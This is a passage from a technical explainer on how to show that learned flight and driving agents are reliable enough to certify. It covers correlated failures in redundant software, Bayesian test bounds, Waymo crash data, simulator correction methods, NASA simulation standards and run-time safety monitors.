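The other way around this problem is redundancy, in which several versions of a program vote on each output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If their failures were independent, two would fail together only about once in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone.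 Agents trained in the same simulator have another reason to fail together, since they have all learned from the same errors in its physics.

Testing also cannot show whether such failures are independent enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would put the risk at 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true risk was over 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli conclude that developers of life-critical software must either accept a requirement that testing can verify or give up on verifying reliability by experiment, and they find neither option "very appealing".

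### What a clean record predicts

A confidence bound does not directly answer the question a pilot might ask, which is how likely the agent is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer it with Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in light of new evidence. They treat the failure rate λ as unknown and, to represent ignorance, begin by giving every possible value equal weight. After t₀ hours without failure, the weight on each rate becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over all the rates gives

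P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failing for some period has an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. After 100 hours without a failure, it has a one in two chance of completing another 100, but only a one in ten chance of completing another 900. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation first.

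The authors admit that this starting point is artificial, since it treats a million failures an hour as no less plausible than one in a million hours. They therefore ask what an observer with real prior beliefs would need. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of the more favourable cases they work out, the observer must already have put that chance at 45.8 per cent before the test, so the 1,000 hours add only about four percentage points. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion can start even closer to 50 per cent.

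### Adding what engineers already know

Supporters of short test programmes can fairly reply that nobody certifies an aircraft on test flights alone. Engineers also have simulations, bench tests, analysis and experience with similar systems, and they can use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with the flight results. But the rule requires a complete prior, with a weight for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one.

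In conservative Bayesian inference, as described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor needs to defend only a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief. The method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion after the test, so the result can't depend on an unnoticed optimistic assumption.

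To see how it works, take a requirement of at most one failure in 1,000 flights, and engineers who are 80 per cent confident that their agent does ten times better, with at most one failure in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior that fits this belief puts the whole 80 per cent at exactly one in 10,000, the worst rate it allows. The remaining 20 per cent goes just above one in 1,000, where the agent breaks the requirement but has the best chance of hiding it. After n flights without failure, the confidence that the agent meets the requirement is

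0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

A hundred flights without a failure raise the engineers' confidence from 80 to 81.4 per cent, and a thousand raise it to about 91. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 1,730 flights. The zero-failure bound, which does not use prior evidence, would require 2,995, so starting from the engineers' prior belief reduces the number needed by over 1,200. The size of that reduction depends heavily on how confident they were initially.

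| Prior confidence in at most 1 failure in 10,000 | Clean flights needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior of 50 per cent or less, the conservative method requires more flights than the simple bound, because it uses the most pessimistic assumptions about whatever the engineers have not specified. It can even make testing useless. If the engineers can say only that they are 80 per cent confident of meeting the requirement, the most pessimistic prior puts the failure rate either just below or just above one in 1,000. A clean record is almost equally likely in both cases, so no number of flights will raise their confidence above 80 per cent. To benefit from testing, they need some evidence that the agent is comfortably better than required.

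*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the method could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount if confidence in them is already relatively high. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on assisted and automated driving, finds that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify fewer real-world miles. These conclusions are compatible because the reduction in testing comes from the prior evidence, not from the Bayesian formula. Statisticians have also studied test results that may be correlated, such as those from a single flight, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites papers on the subject from 2023 and 2024.

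Good prior evidence is hard to get for a new kind of agent. A team's record of success gives only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and one started with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86 per cent, even on the generous assumption that the new project is just like the old ones. Learned flight agents have hardly any service record, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation and would be only as good as the simulator.

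A good prior does not make the one-in-a-billion target practical to test either. Engineers who were 80 per cent confident that their agent was ten times better than the target would still need about 1.7 billion hours without a failure to raise that confidence to 95 per cent.

### What road mileage can show

Driverless cars are the best example of a learned system with enough real-world exposure to measure. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked out how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per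 hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to cover 8.8 billion miles.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem. Earlier versions of the method covered tests with no failures, which is the expected result for a nuclear protection system, but a fleet that drives far enough will have some crashes.

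Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the smaller of the RAND distances. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same parts of five US metropolitan areas.

| Outcome of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo crashes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
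| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3 |

This is strong evidence about injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The 95 per cent reduction in the most serious crashes is less precise because it is based on only about three events. Allowing for random variation alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, but even 85 per cent would be a large improvement.

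An outside study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human ones. *Rise of the machines*, the researchers' account of the study, explains that Waymo has to report even trivial contacts, so they read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one.

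The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that empty cars may make the injury figures look too good, since a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has no one inside who could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the fall in injuries is due to empty seats.

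Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Even if there had been none, the zero-failure bound would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate that RAND started from. That national rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only city streets in places with little snow. Waymo's record also pools many software releases, so it does not describe one fixed agent. Other robotaxi companies provide even less evidence. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

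Cars are an easier case than aircraft because human drivers crash often enough to provide a measurable standard. At 25 miles per hour, RAND's figure is equivalent to about one death in 3.7 million hours, a rate about 270 times the aviation limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. Waymo's entire record amounts to about 11 million hours at that speed, while showing that a system meets the aviation limit would take 3 billion. Waymo gathered most of this evidence while its cars were already carrying passengers. The company says it uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before it goes out, then uses crash statistics to check that judgement.

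## The case that simulation can carry the load if live tests correct it

No developer can fly an agent for 3 billion hours before a regulator approves it, but a simulator can run continuously on thousands of processors. Simulated hours are weak evidence if the simulator is inaccurate, so some researchers propose measuring its error. They would run the agent on the real machine a few dozen times, repeat the same runs in the simulator, and use the differences to correct the results of thousands or millions of further simulated runs. Live tests would then mainly check the simulator's predictions.

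### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of true measurements with a large set of predictions. An astronomer might classify a few hundred galaxies by eye and let software label the rest. The software makes mistakes, but the galaxies with both labels show how large the mistakes are on average. In robot testing, a live run is the true measurement and a simulated run is the prediction. The procedure has four steps:

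1. Draw many scenarios at random from the conditions the agent will meet in service.
2. Run the agent on all of them in the simulator and average its scores.
3. Draw a few more scenarios in the same way, and run each one both in reality and in simulation.
4. Average the differences between the real and simulated scores, and add the result to the simulated average.

With N simulated runs and n pairs, this gives

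estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

where f is a simulated score and y a real one. The first average is off by the simulator's average error. The second measures that error, so the two cancel out, even if the simulator is badly biased. Chance still affects both averages, and the variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

More computing shrinks the first term, but only more live runs shrink the second.

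Suppose that an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. Engineers then run 50 scenarios both ways, with these results:

| | Simulation succeeds | Simulation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reality succeeds | 40 | 1 |
| Reality fails | 4 | 5 |

Reality succeeds 41 times and the simulation 44 times, so the simulator is too optimistic by 3 runs in 50, or 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 90 − 6 = 84 per cent. The live runs alone would have given 82 per cent, with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 50), or about 5.4 points. The differences between the paired scores have a variance of 5/50 − 0.06² = 0.0964, so the standard error of the corrected estimate is

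√(0.09/10,000 + 0.0964/50) ≈ 4.4 points

Engineers would need about 76 live runs to do as well without the simulator.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs, so running 10 million simulations instead of 10,000 would cut the standard error only from 4.40 points to 4.39. A simulator that predicts poorly can make the estimate less precise than the live runs alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes how to remedy this by multiplying every simulated score by a weight that engineers can reduce when the simulator is little help. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74 and lowers the standard error to 4.2 points.

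With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times what it would be from the live runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. In the example ρ is 0.63, so simulation can replace at most 39 per cent of the live runs. For one live run with simulation to give the same variance as ten without it, ρ must reach 0.95, and to match a thousand it must reach 0.9995.

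### Savings on a real robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their version, SureSim, gives confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples, where the standard errors above are only approximate. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a virtual copy of each from a single photograph. They took over 2,100 more from a library of virtual objects for the simulation-only runs.

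The arm ran two policies. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations and was tested on other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had fine-tuned on seven objects. Both had learned from demonstrations, not by trial and error in a simulator, but SureSim requires only a fixed policy and its scores. Each run was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping an object but failing to place it.

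To improve the simulator's predictions, the researchers gave the real and simulated policies the same random seed. They also averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square around the real one, because a tiny shift could turn a success into a failure.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|
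| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

All three results are based on 60 paired trials. For the tomato policy, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. These modest savings would reduce a campaign of 100 flights to 75 or 80.

The last row is the most worrying for certification. Once the researchers removed the hardest starting position, π₀ succeeded more often and its real scores varied less, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. A certifiable agent should succeed almost every time, so a useful simulator would have to predict its rare failures, which is much harder than predicting that an awkward starting position will cause trouble.

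SureSim's guarantee also requires the simulation-only scenarios to come from the same population as the live ones. The researchers removed library objects that had no real counterpart, such as plates, but the library and the toys were still not drawn from one population. For an aircraft, the simulated weather, opponents and faults would likewise have to occur as often as they will in service.

The choice of statistical method also matters. The researchers tested a related technique, control variates, in an experiment where one simulator setting stood in for reality, which let them check the answers. As they added simulations, the technique's intervals seemed to contain the true value less often. An engineer could easily see such a narrow interval and wrongly assume the estimate was precise.

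### Using simulators to place bets

Pairing every live run with a matching simulated run can be difficult, especially when nobody can reconstruct the exact conditions of a flight. *X4Val* (2026) instead uses a neural network to predict the real result, and trains it to reduce the variance of the final estimate as well as predict accurately. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that this still requires pairing each live trial with a prediction, and that the guarantee holds only for large samples. Their own method needs neither pairs nor large samples.

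Suppose the method is testing the claim that an agent's true success rate is 50 per cent. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each live run at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, so reaching that amount rules out 50 per cent. The method tests every other possible success rate in the same way, and the certificate is the range of rates it does not rule out.

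After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − m)

where y is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), m is the success rate under test and λ is the stake. Simulators set the stake. If they predict an average score of s with variance v, the full stake is

λ = (s − m) ÷ (v + (s − m)²)

Suppose that m is 0.5 and the simulators predict 90 per cent success, so v is 0.09. The stake is 1.6 and each success multiplies the money by 1.8, so six successes in a row take it past £20. If the simulators predicted 60 per cent, the stake would be smaller and it would take 17 successes in a row. If they predicted 20 per cent, the bet would be on failure and each success would lose money, so 50 per cent would stay in the certificate. A bad simulator therefore makes the certificate wider than necessary, but still valid. With several simulators, the method gives more weight to those that have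 predicted the live results well so far.

The certificate contains the true average with 95 per cent probability, even if the simulators are poor. It remains valid if testers check it after every run and stop whenever they like, whereas an ordinary confidence interval would not. The method assumes that the agent stays the same, that scores have known limits, and that live runs are independent samples of the conditions of interest. Flight tests tend to violate the last assumption, which the zero-failure bound also relies on.

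Chen and Weng tested the method on a humanoid robot following joystick commands, a wheeled robot arm lining up with a target, and a four-legged robot knocked by a swinging pendulum. Across these tests and some artificial data, the certificates were on average 52 per cent narrower than those from the other methods they compared. The reduction was 32 per cent with up to 30 live trials and only 10 per cent with up to ten.

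Part of this gain came without simulating the robots. For the robot arm and the four-legged robot, the researchers replayed old test results and had no matching simulator, so they used a bank of artificial probability distributions, each with its own average and spread. These contained no physics, yet they helped the gambler choose good stakes. The results support the betting method, but they are weaker evidence that detailed simulation can replace live trials. The humanoid test is more relevant because it also used three versions of a physics simulator. These versions did about as well as much larger artificial banks and narrowed the certificate faster in the early trials.

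### Why rare failures escape the correction

Both methods estimate an average, and an agent can have an excellent average while failing too often to certify. For failures, the argument depends on a simple inequality:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(reality fails where simulation succeeds)

With enough computing, simulation can estimate the first term on the right to one in a billion or better, but only paired live runs can measure the second. If 50 pairs include no case where the live run failed and the simulation succeeded, the probability of such a case may still be as high as 5.8 per cent, by the same reasoning that limits what a clean test record can show. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion pairs, so using the simulator would not reduce the flying required.

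The standard-error formula can hide this problem. If all 50 pairs agree, the differences have no variance and the formula gives a standard error close to zero. The estimate then looks almost perfect, even though 50 pairs may be too few to reveal a rare disagreement. SureSim avoids this by using intervals designed for small samples.

Betting has the same limit as the zero-failure bound. One success can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1/m, because a larger stake could leave the gambler in debt after a failure. After n straight successes, the gambler has at most (1/m)ⁿ pounds and can rule out only success rates for which mⁿ is below 0.05. After 100 successes in 100 live runs, no set of simulators can bring the upper limit on the failure rate below about 3 per cent.

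An average correction can also hide where the simulator is wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of simulated runs in every kind of weather. In reality it does just as well in calm air, but succeeds only 30 per cent of the time in strong gusts, which occur on one flight in ten. Its true average is 84 per cent. If engineers choose the pairs at random, the correction will be about 6 points, which is right on average but far too small for a gusty day. If they fly only in calm air because gusts are dangerous, the correction will be zero and they will report 90 per cent.

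Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating live trials where the simulator and reality differ most. This would help if engineers already had some idea where those differences were, and if they adjusted the statistics for the uneven sampling.

Even if engineers paired every test point from the F-16 trials with a simulated run, they could not get a valid estimate of any one agent's failure rate. Several agents shared the test points, and the crews chose those points to answer test questions instead of sampling them at random from the conditions expected in service.

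### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can still find failures that would take centuries to appear in flight. Importance sampling does this by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in reality, then giving each failure less weight to correct for the difference. If a scenario has probability p in reality and q in the simulator, each failure in that scenario counts as p/q of a failure.

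Suppose that a severe gust occurs on one flight in 100,000, and that the agent crashes in one such gust out of ten but never otherwise. Its true failure rate is one in a million, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes. Engineers could instead put the gust into half of the runs. In 2,000 runs, the agent would meet it about 1,000 times and crash about 100 times. Each crash would have a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002, which gives

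100 × 0.00002 ÷ 2,000 = 1 in a million

The engineers get the same answer with about the same precision, using one fifty-thousandth of the runs. But they need to know how often the gust occurs. If it is ten times more common than they think, the crash rate is also ten times higher than they estimate. Badithela and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that used importance sampling to test a self-driving policy. They argue that the real mix of conditions is hard to reproduce in a simulator, and that any error biases the result.

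Importance sampling also works best when engineers know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Adaptive stress testing can help find them. A second learning agent controls disturbances such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It earns a reward for making the agent being tested fail and loses points for using improbable disturbances, so it learns to find the most likely route to an accident. This is typically a sequence of small problems that together lead to a crash, though none is alarming alone. Engineers can retrain the tested agent on that sequence or try a safe version of it in flight. But the search produces examples of failures without estimating how often they occur, and it may miss dangerous conditions even when it finds no failures.

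Neither technique can find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. The interceptor aircraft, for example, received data more slowly in flight than in training. A search that varied only the wind and the target's path would never have tried the slower link. It could have found the problem only if engineers had already suspected that the data rate mattered and chosen to vary it. Once a flight has revealed a missing effect, engineers can add it to the simulator and search for other ways it could cause a failure.

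### A limit on the error everywhere

A supporter of simulation can reply that pass/fail scores discard information. If the simulator predicts that an aircraft will clear a ridge by 300 feet and it clears it by 290, a pass/fail score records only that the outcomes agree and omits the ten-foot error. If engineers could prove that the error never exceeds 50 feet anywhere in the operational domain, every simulated run that cleared the ridge by more than 50 feet would be safe in reality, and a billion simulated runs would provide almost as much evidence as a billion flights.

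Simulation-gap functions aim to provide this type of limit. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) introduced them in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*. The engineer has a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator. For every state x and command u, the function γ(x, u) limits how far the two can differ after one time step:

|simulator's next state − model's next state| ≤ γ(x, u)

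The engineer then designs a controller that works in the simple model despite any disturbance up to γ.

To calculate γ, the researchers run the model and the simulator from a grid of starting states and fit a function that lies above all the differences they observe. They add a margin for the states between grid points, which assumes that neither the model nor the simulator changes too sharply from one point to the next. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the method to simulators with random noise. In a noisy simulation of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, a controller from the 2024 method hit obstacles 44 times in 1,000 runs. A controller from the new method had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, because it gives about 96 per cent confidence that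 the average path is safe and does not cover each individual run.

The main limitation is that γ measures the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, so the 2026 paper's guarantee holds in the real world only if that simulator is accurate. The paper tests only a simulated TurtleBot and a simulated pendulum, and it lists measurement against real-world data as future work. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network but also measures the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator.

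Scale is another obstacle. The TurtleBot has only three state variables (two for position and one for direction), and collecting its data took 8.7 hours. A basic model of a rigid aircraft has about twelve. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and 10²⁴ for twelve, which is too many to test in flight. A limit on the error of a fighter simulator would therefore have to rely on physical arguments about how the error can vary between tested points.

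### How a simulator earns credibility

NASA has had to face this problem because it often can't test a spacecraft in its real environment before relying on it. It developed its rules for simulation in response to a 2004 report and the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements and sets out five factors for judging a simulator: the origin of its data, whether the code does what its designers intended, how well the results match reality, who has reviewed it, and how well its developers managed the work. Assessors can grade each factor from 0 to 4. NASA advises against combining the grades, so high grades on other factors cannot make up for a poor match with reality.

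| Grade for match with reality | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough evidence for any other grade |
| 1 | The concept behind the model suits the problem |
| 2 | Some important outputs match data from a similar system |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, at points spanning much of its operating range |
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, at points spanning its whole operating range |

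A more detailed simulator that meets the same conditions can sometimes replace the real data. The main distinction is between where someone has checked the simulator and where the machine will operate. A hundred good matches in the middle of an aircraft's operating range do not justify a grade of 4 if the aircraft will also fly at the edges.

Without published comparisons, outsiders cannot grade the simulators used in the fighter trials. The grade would also depend on the aircraft, because flights of the modified X-62A might count only as data from a similar system when grading a simulator for a standard F-16.

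In its handbook for applying the standard, NASA (2026) recommends deciding what counts as a good match before comparing the simulator with reality. Otherwise, a team short of money or time may be tempted to accept whatever match it gets. NASA also warns that a flight simulator may need hundreds of adjustments to match the real vehicle, and that a change that improves one scenario can make another worse. Engineers should therefore tune on some of the data and check the result on the rest. The same precaution applies to paired runs, because a simulator tuned to fit 50 flights will look too accurate if engineers measure its error on those same flights.

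The handbook gives a grade of 4 to a model that predicts how much power the International Space Station's solar panels produce when other parts of the station shade them. Engineers compared its predictions with video and electrical measurements from orbit across the whole operating range. They could do this because the station follows a predictable path and the model has a narrow task. An air combat simulator, by contrast, has to represent an opponent who is trying to do something unexpected.

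Air traffic control lies in between, and has far more data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the airspace that London's area controllers manage. A digital twin is a simulation that draws on data from the real system it represents. This one has records of over 20 million flights since 2016. Developers use it to train and test agents that give instructions to aircraft. The twin varies climb rates, speeds and pilots' delays to reflect the spread in real traffic, so an agent cannot just memorise perfect flight paths.

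The team replayed a week of real traffic from July 2019 and compared the twin's predictions with radar records. They also tested BADA, a standard industry model, on descents of the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft type in that airspace.

| Average error in descent | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 17 knots | 23 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |

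The twin is clearly better, but its predictions for a single flight can still be poor. If an error of 566 feet per minute lasted two minutes, the aircraft would be more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, and controllers usually keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically. The twin is better at reproducing the range of behaviour across many flights, which is what an agent needs to practise against. Its distribution of descent times differed from the real one by an average of about 32 seconds. The team acknowledges that such figures are hard to interpret because no regulator has yet said how small they must be.

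The team did have a threshold for a second test, which recreated 31 exercises from the course that trains human controllers. Instructors judged that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles sideways would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft, and the average error in every exercise was well below both limits. Basing limits on how errors affect the task is a good example for other fields. However, the test compared the twin with the training college's simulator, not with real aircraft, and an average can hide a large error at the moment two aircraft pass.

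A companion paper, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026), organises such results into a formal argument that the twin "has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Training an agent and certifying it are different uses, and Pepper and colleagues present their evidence only as a step towards a safety case. Even with 20 million recorded flights, users still have to set up by hand the emergencies in which an agent's mistakes would matter most, such as radio failures, cabin decompressions and intrusions into the airspace. Pepper and colleagues also write that it is unclear whether regulators should assess the twin and the agent separately or together, since the two may interact in ways that testing each alone would not reveal.

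## The case for relying on a safety monitor around the agent

Neither flight tests nor simulation can easily show that an agent almost never fails. A safety monitor is meant to make the agent's failures harmless. Supporters argue that if engineers can prove that this simpler system works, they do not have to prove the same of the agent, and certification can concentrate on the monitor.

Engineers call this run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller backs up a high-performance one. A 2001 article on its use in aerospace described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

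### How a monitor takes over

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the international standards body ASTM, describes how to build such a system, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees. The monitor then compares the checked data with preset limits. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, a switch transfers control from the agent to a recovery function, which is a manoeuvre or controller that engineers have already shown to be safe.

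The aircraft must never cross the limit itself, so the monitor has to act earlier, at a trigger threshold. Suppose that an aircraft is descending at 300 feet per second towards its minimum height. The monitor takes half a second to react, and the recovery then slows the descent at 3 g, or about 97 feet per second every second. Before it levels out, the aircraft loses

300 × 0.5 + 300² ÷ (2 × 96.6) ≈ 616 feet

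The threshold must be at least that far above the minimum. If engineers set it much higher, the monitor will interrupt safe flying, so they also have to keep the false alarm rate acceptable.

A monitor is useful only in conditions where it can detect the danger and a recovery function can still deal with it. ASTM calls these conditions the system's coverage and does not allow operation outside them.

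Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16s, is the standard's main example. The system predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If it foresees a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control once the path is clear. The unproven component is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths. The Air Force could reduce that risk without first proving that its pilots would always stay conscious, and supporters of run-time assurance want to treat learned agents the same way.

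Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the ASTM standard, write that a monitor needs the same level of assurance that the agent would have needed without one. The advantage is that engineers can apply that level to something much simpler. They may also be able to upgrade the agent after certification with little further approval, which ASTM lists as a benefit, whereas a safety claim based on the agent's own test record has to be established again after retraining. Under the standard, however, designers should not use a monitor to make up for a badly designed agent.

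### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A used a system of this type long before it carried AI. Its safety trips, proven in the late 1990s, monitor over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said things "still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip, but then slowly improve.

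*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists examples of what safety trips may monitor: airspeed, g-forces, roll rate, angle of attack, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. The limits keep experiments well within what an F-16 can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

This is why Gray could call every AI flight "low risk", meaning that the risk at each test point was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". The protection from the trips and the pilot did not depend on how good the agent was, so the label describes the protected flight and is not a measure of the agent's quality. This independence also explains how the programme could change software so quickly. Edwards Air Force Base reports that teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights,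 and an official told AFRL that engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours.

This arrangement would be harder to use in service. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a proposed test in which a learned agent would fly the X-62A or a Learjet in formation with another aircraft. The trips would check only the state of the agent's own aircraft, while a separate monitor would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range, with the safety pilot as a backup. The plan also restricted flights to daylight, good weather and a safe height, with no enemy and almost no other traffic. An uncrewed fighter could not be limited to such conditions and would have no pilot on board to take control. It would need an automatic recovery that works wherever the agent might endanger the aircraft.

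### Multiplying the failure rates

With a monitor in place, an accident requires two failures. Suppose that an agent nears a limit once in 10 flight hours and would crash each time without help, and that the monitor fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is

0.1 per hour × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one in 100,000 hours. This is a huge improvement on one crash every 10 hours. It also assumes a monitor no better than statistical testing can verify. However, the rate is still 10,000 times the aviation ceiling for a catastrophic failure.

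| Agent nears a limit once in | Monitor fails once in | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 hours | 100 million demands | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 hours | 1 million demands | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100,000 hours | 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ |

With the original agent, the monitor would have to fail no more than once in 100 million demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million demands without a failure, so engineers would have to rely on proof and analysis. The last row keeps the original monitor but requires a far better agent. Showing that the agent nears a limit so rarely would take about 300,000 hours in which it never approached one, and the regulator would again have to measure the agent.

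Two monitors that each fail once in 10,000 demands would also reach 10⁻⁹ with the original agent, but only if they failed independently, which two copies of the same software would not. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern in nuclear control systems is faults common to every identical copy, and engineers defend against them by using different designs. Different designs help, but separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs.

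A faulty sensor can defeat the agent and the monitor together. Suppose that both use an altimeter that, once in a million hours, reads 1,000 feet too high without warning. The agent may then descend into a hill while the monitor calculates that there is plenty of room. The accident rate becomes roughly

(rate of approaches × monitor's failure probability) + rate of shared faults = 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶

The total is about 1,000 times the target, and improving the monitor's software will not reduce the second term. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of GPS and loss of sensing among the events that could lead to several hazards at once. ASTM's input manager can catch some of these faults by checking sensor readings against one another and against how an aircraft can physically move. It would need an independent measurement of height to catch the faulty altimeter.

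Even working sensors may not reveal the danger. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) gives the example of a car whose sensor recognises dry roads but cannot distinguish ice from off-road ground. The monitor then has to estimate the risk from a series of ambiguous readings instead of simply checking each reading against a limit.

### What a flight under a monitor tests

A live test with an active monitor tests the agent and monitor as a pair, which is the right thing to test if they will also operate together in service. But the results provide less evidence about the agent alone, because when the monitor intervenes, testers can't see whether the agent would have turned away a moment later or flown into the ground.

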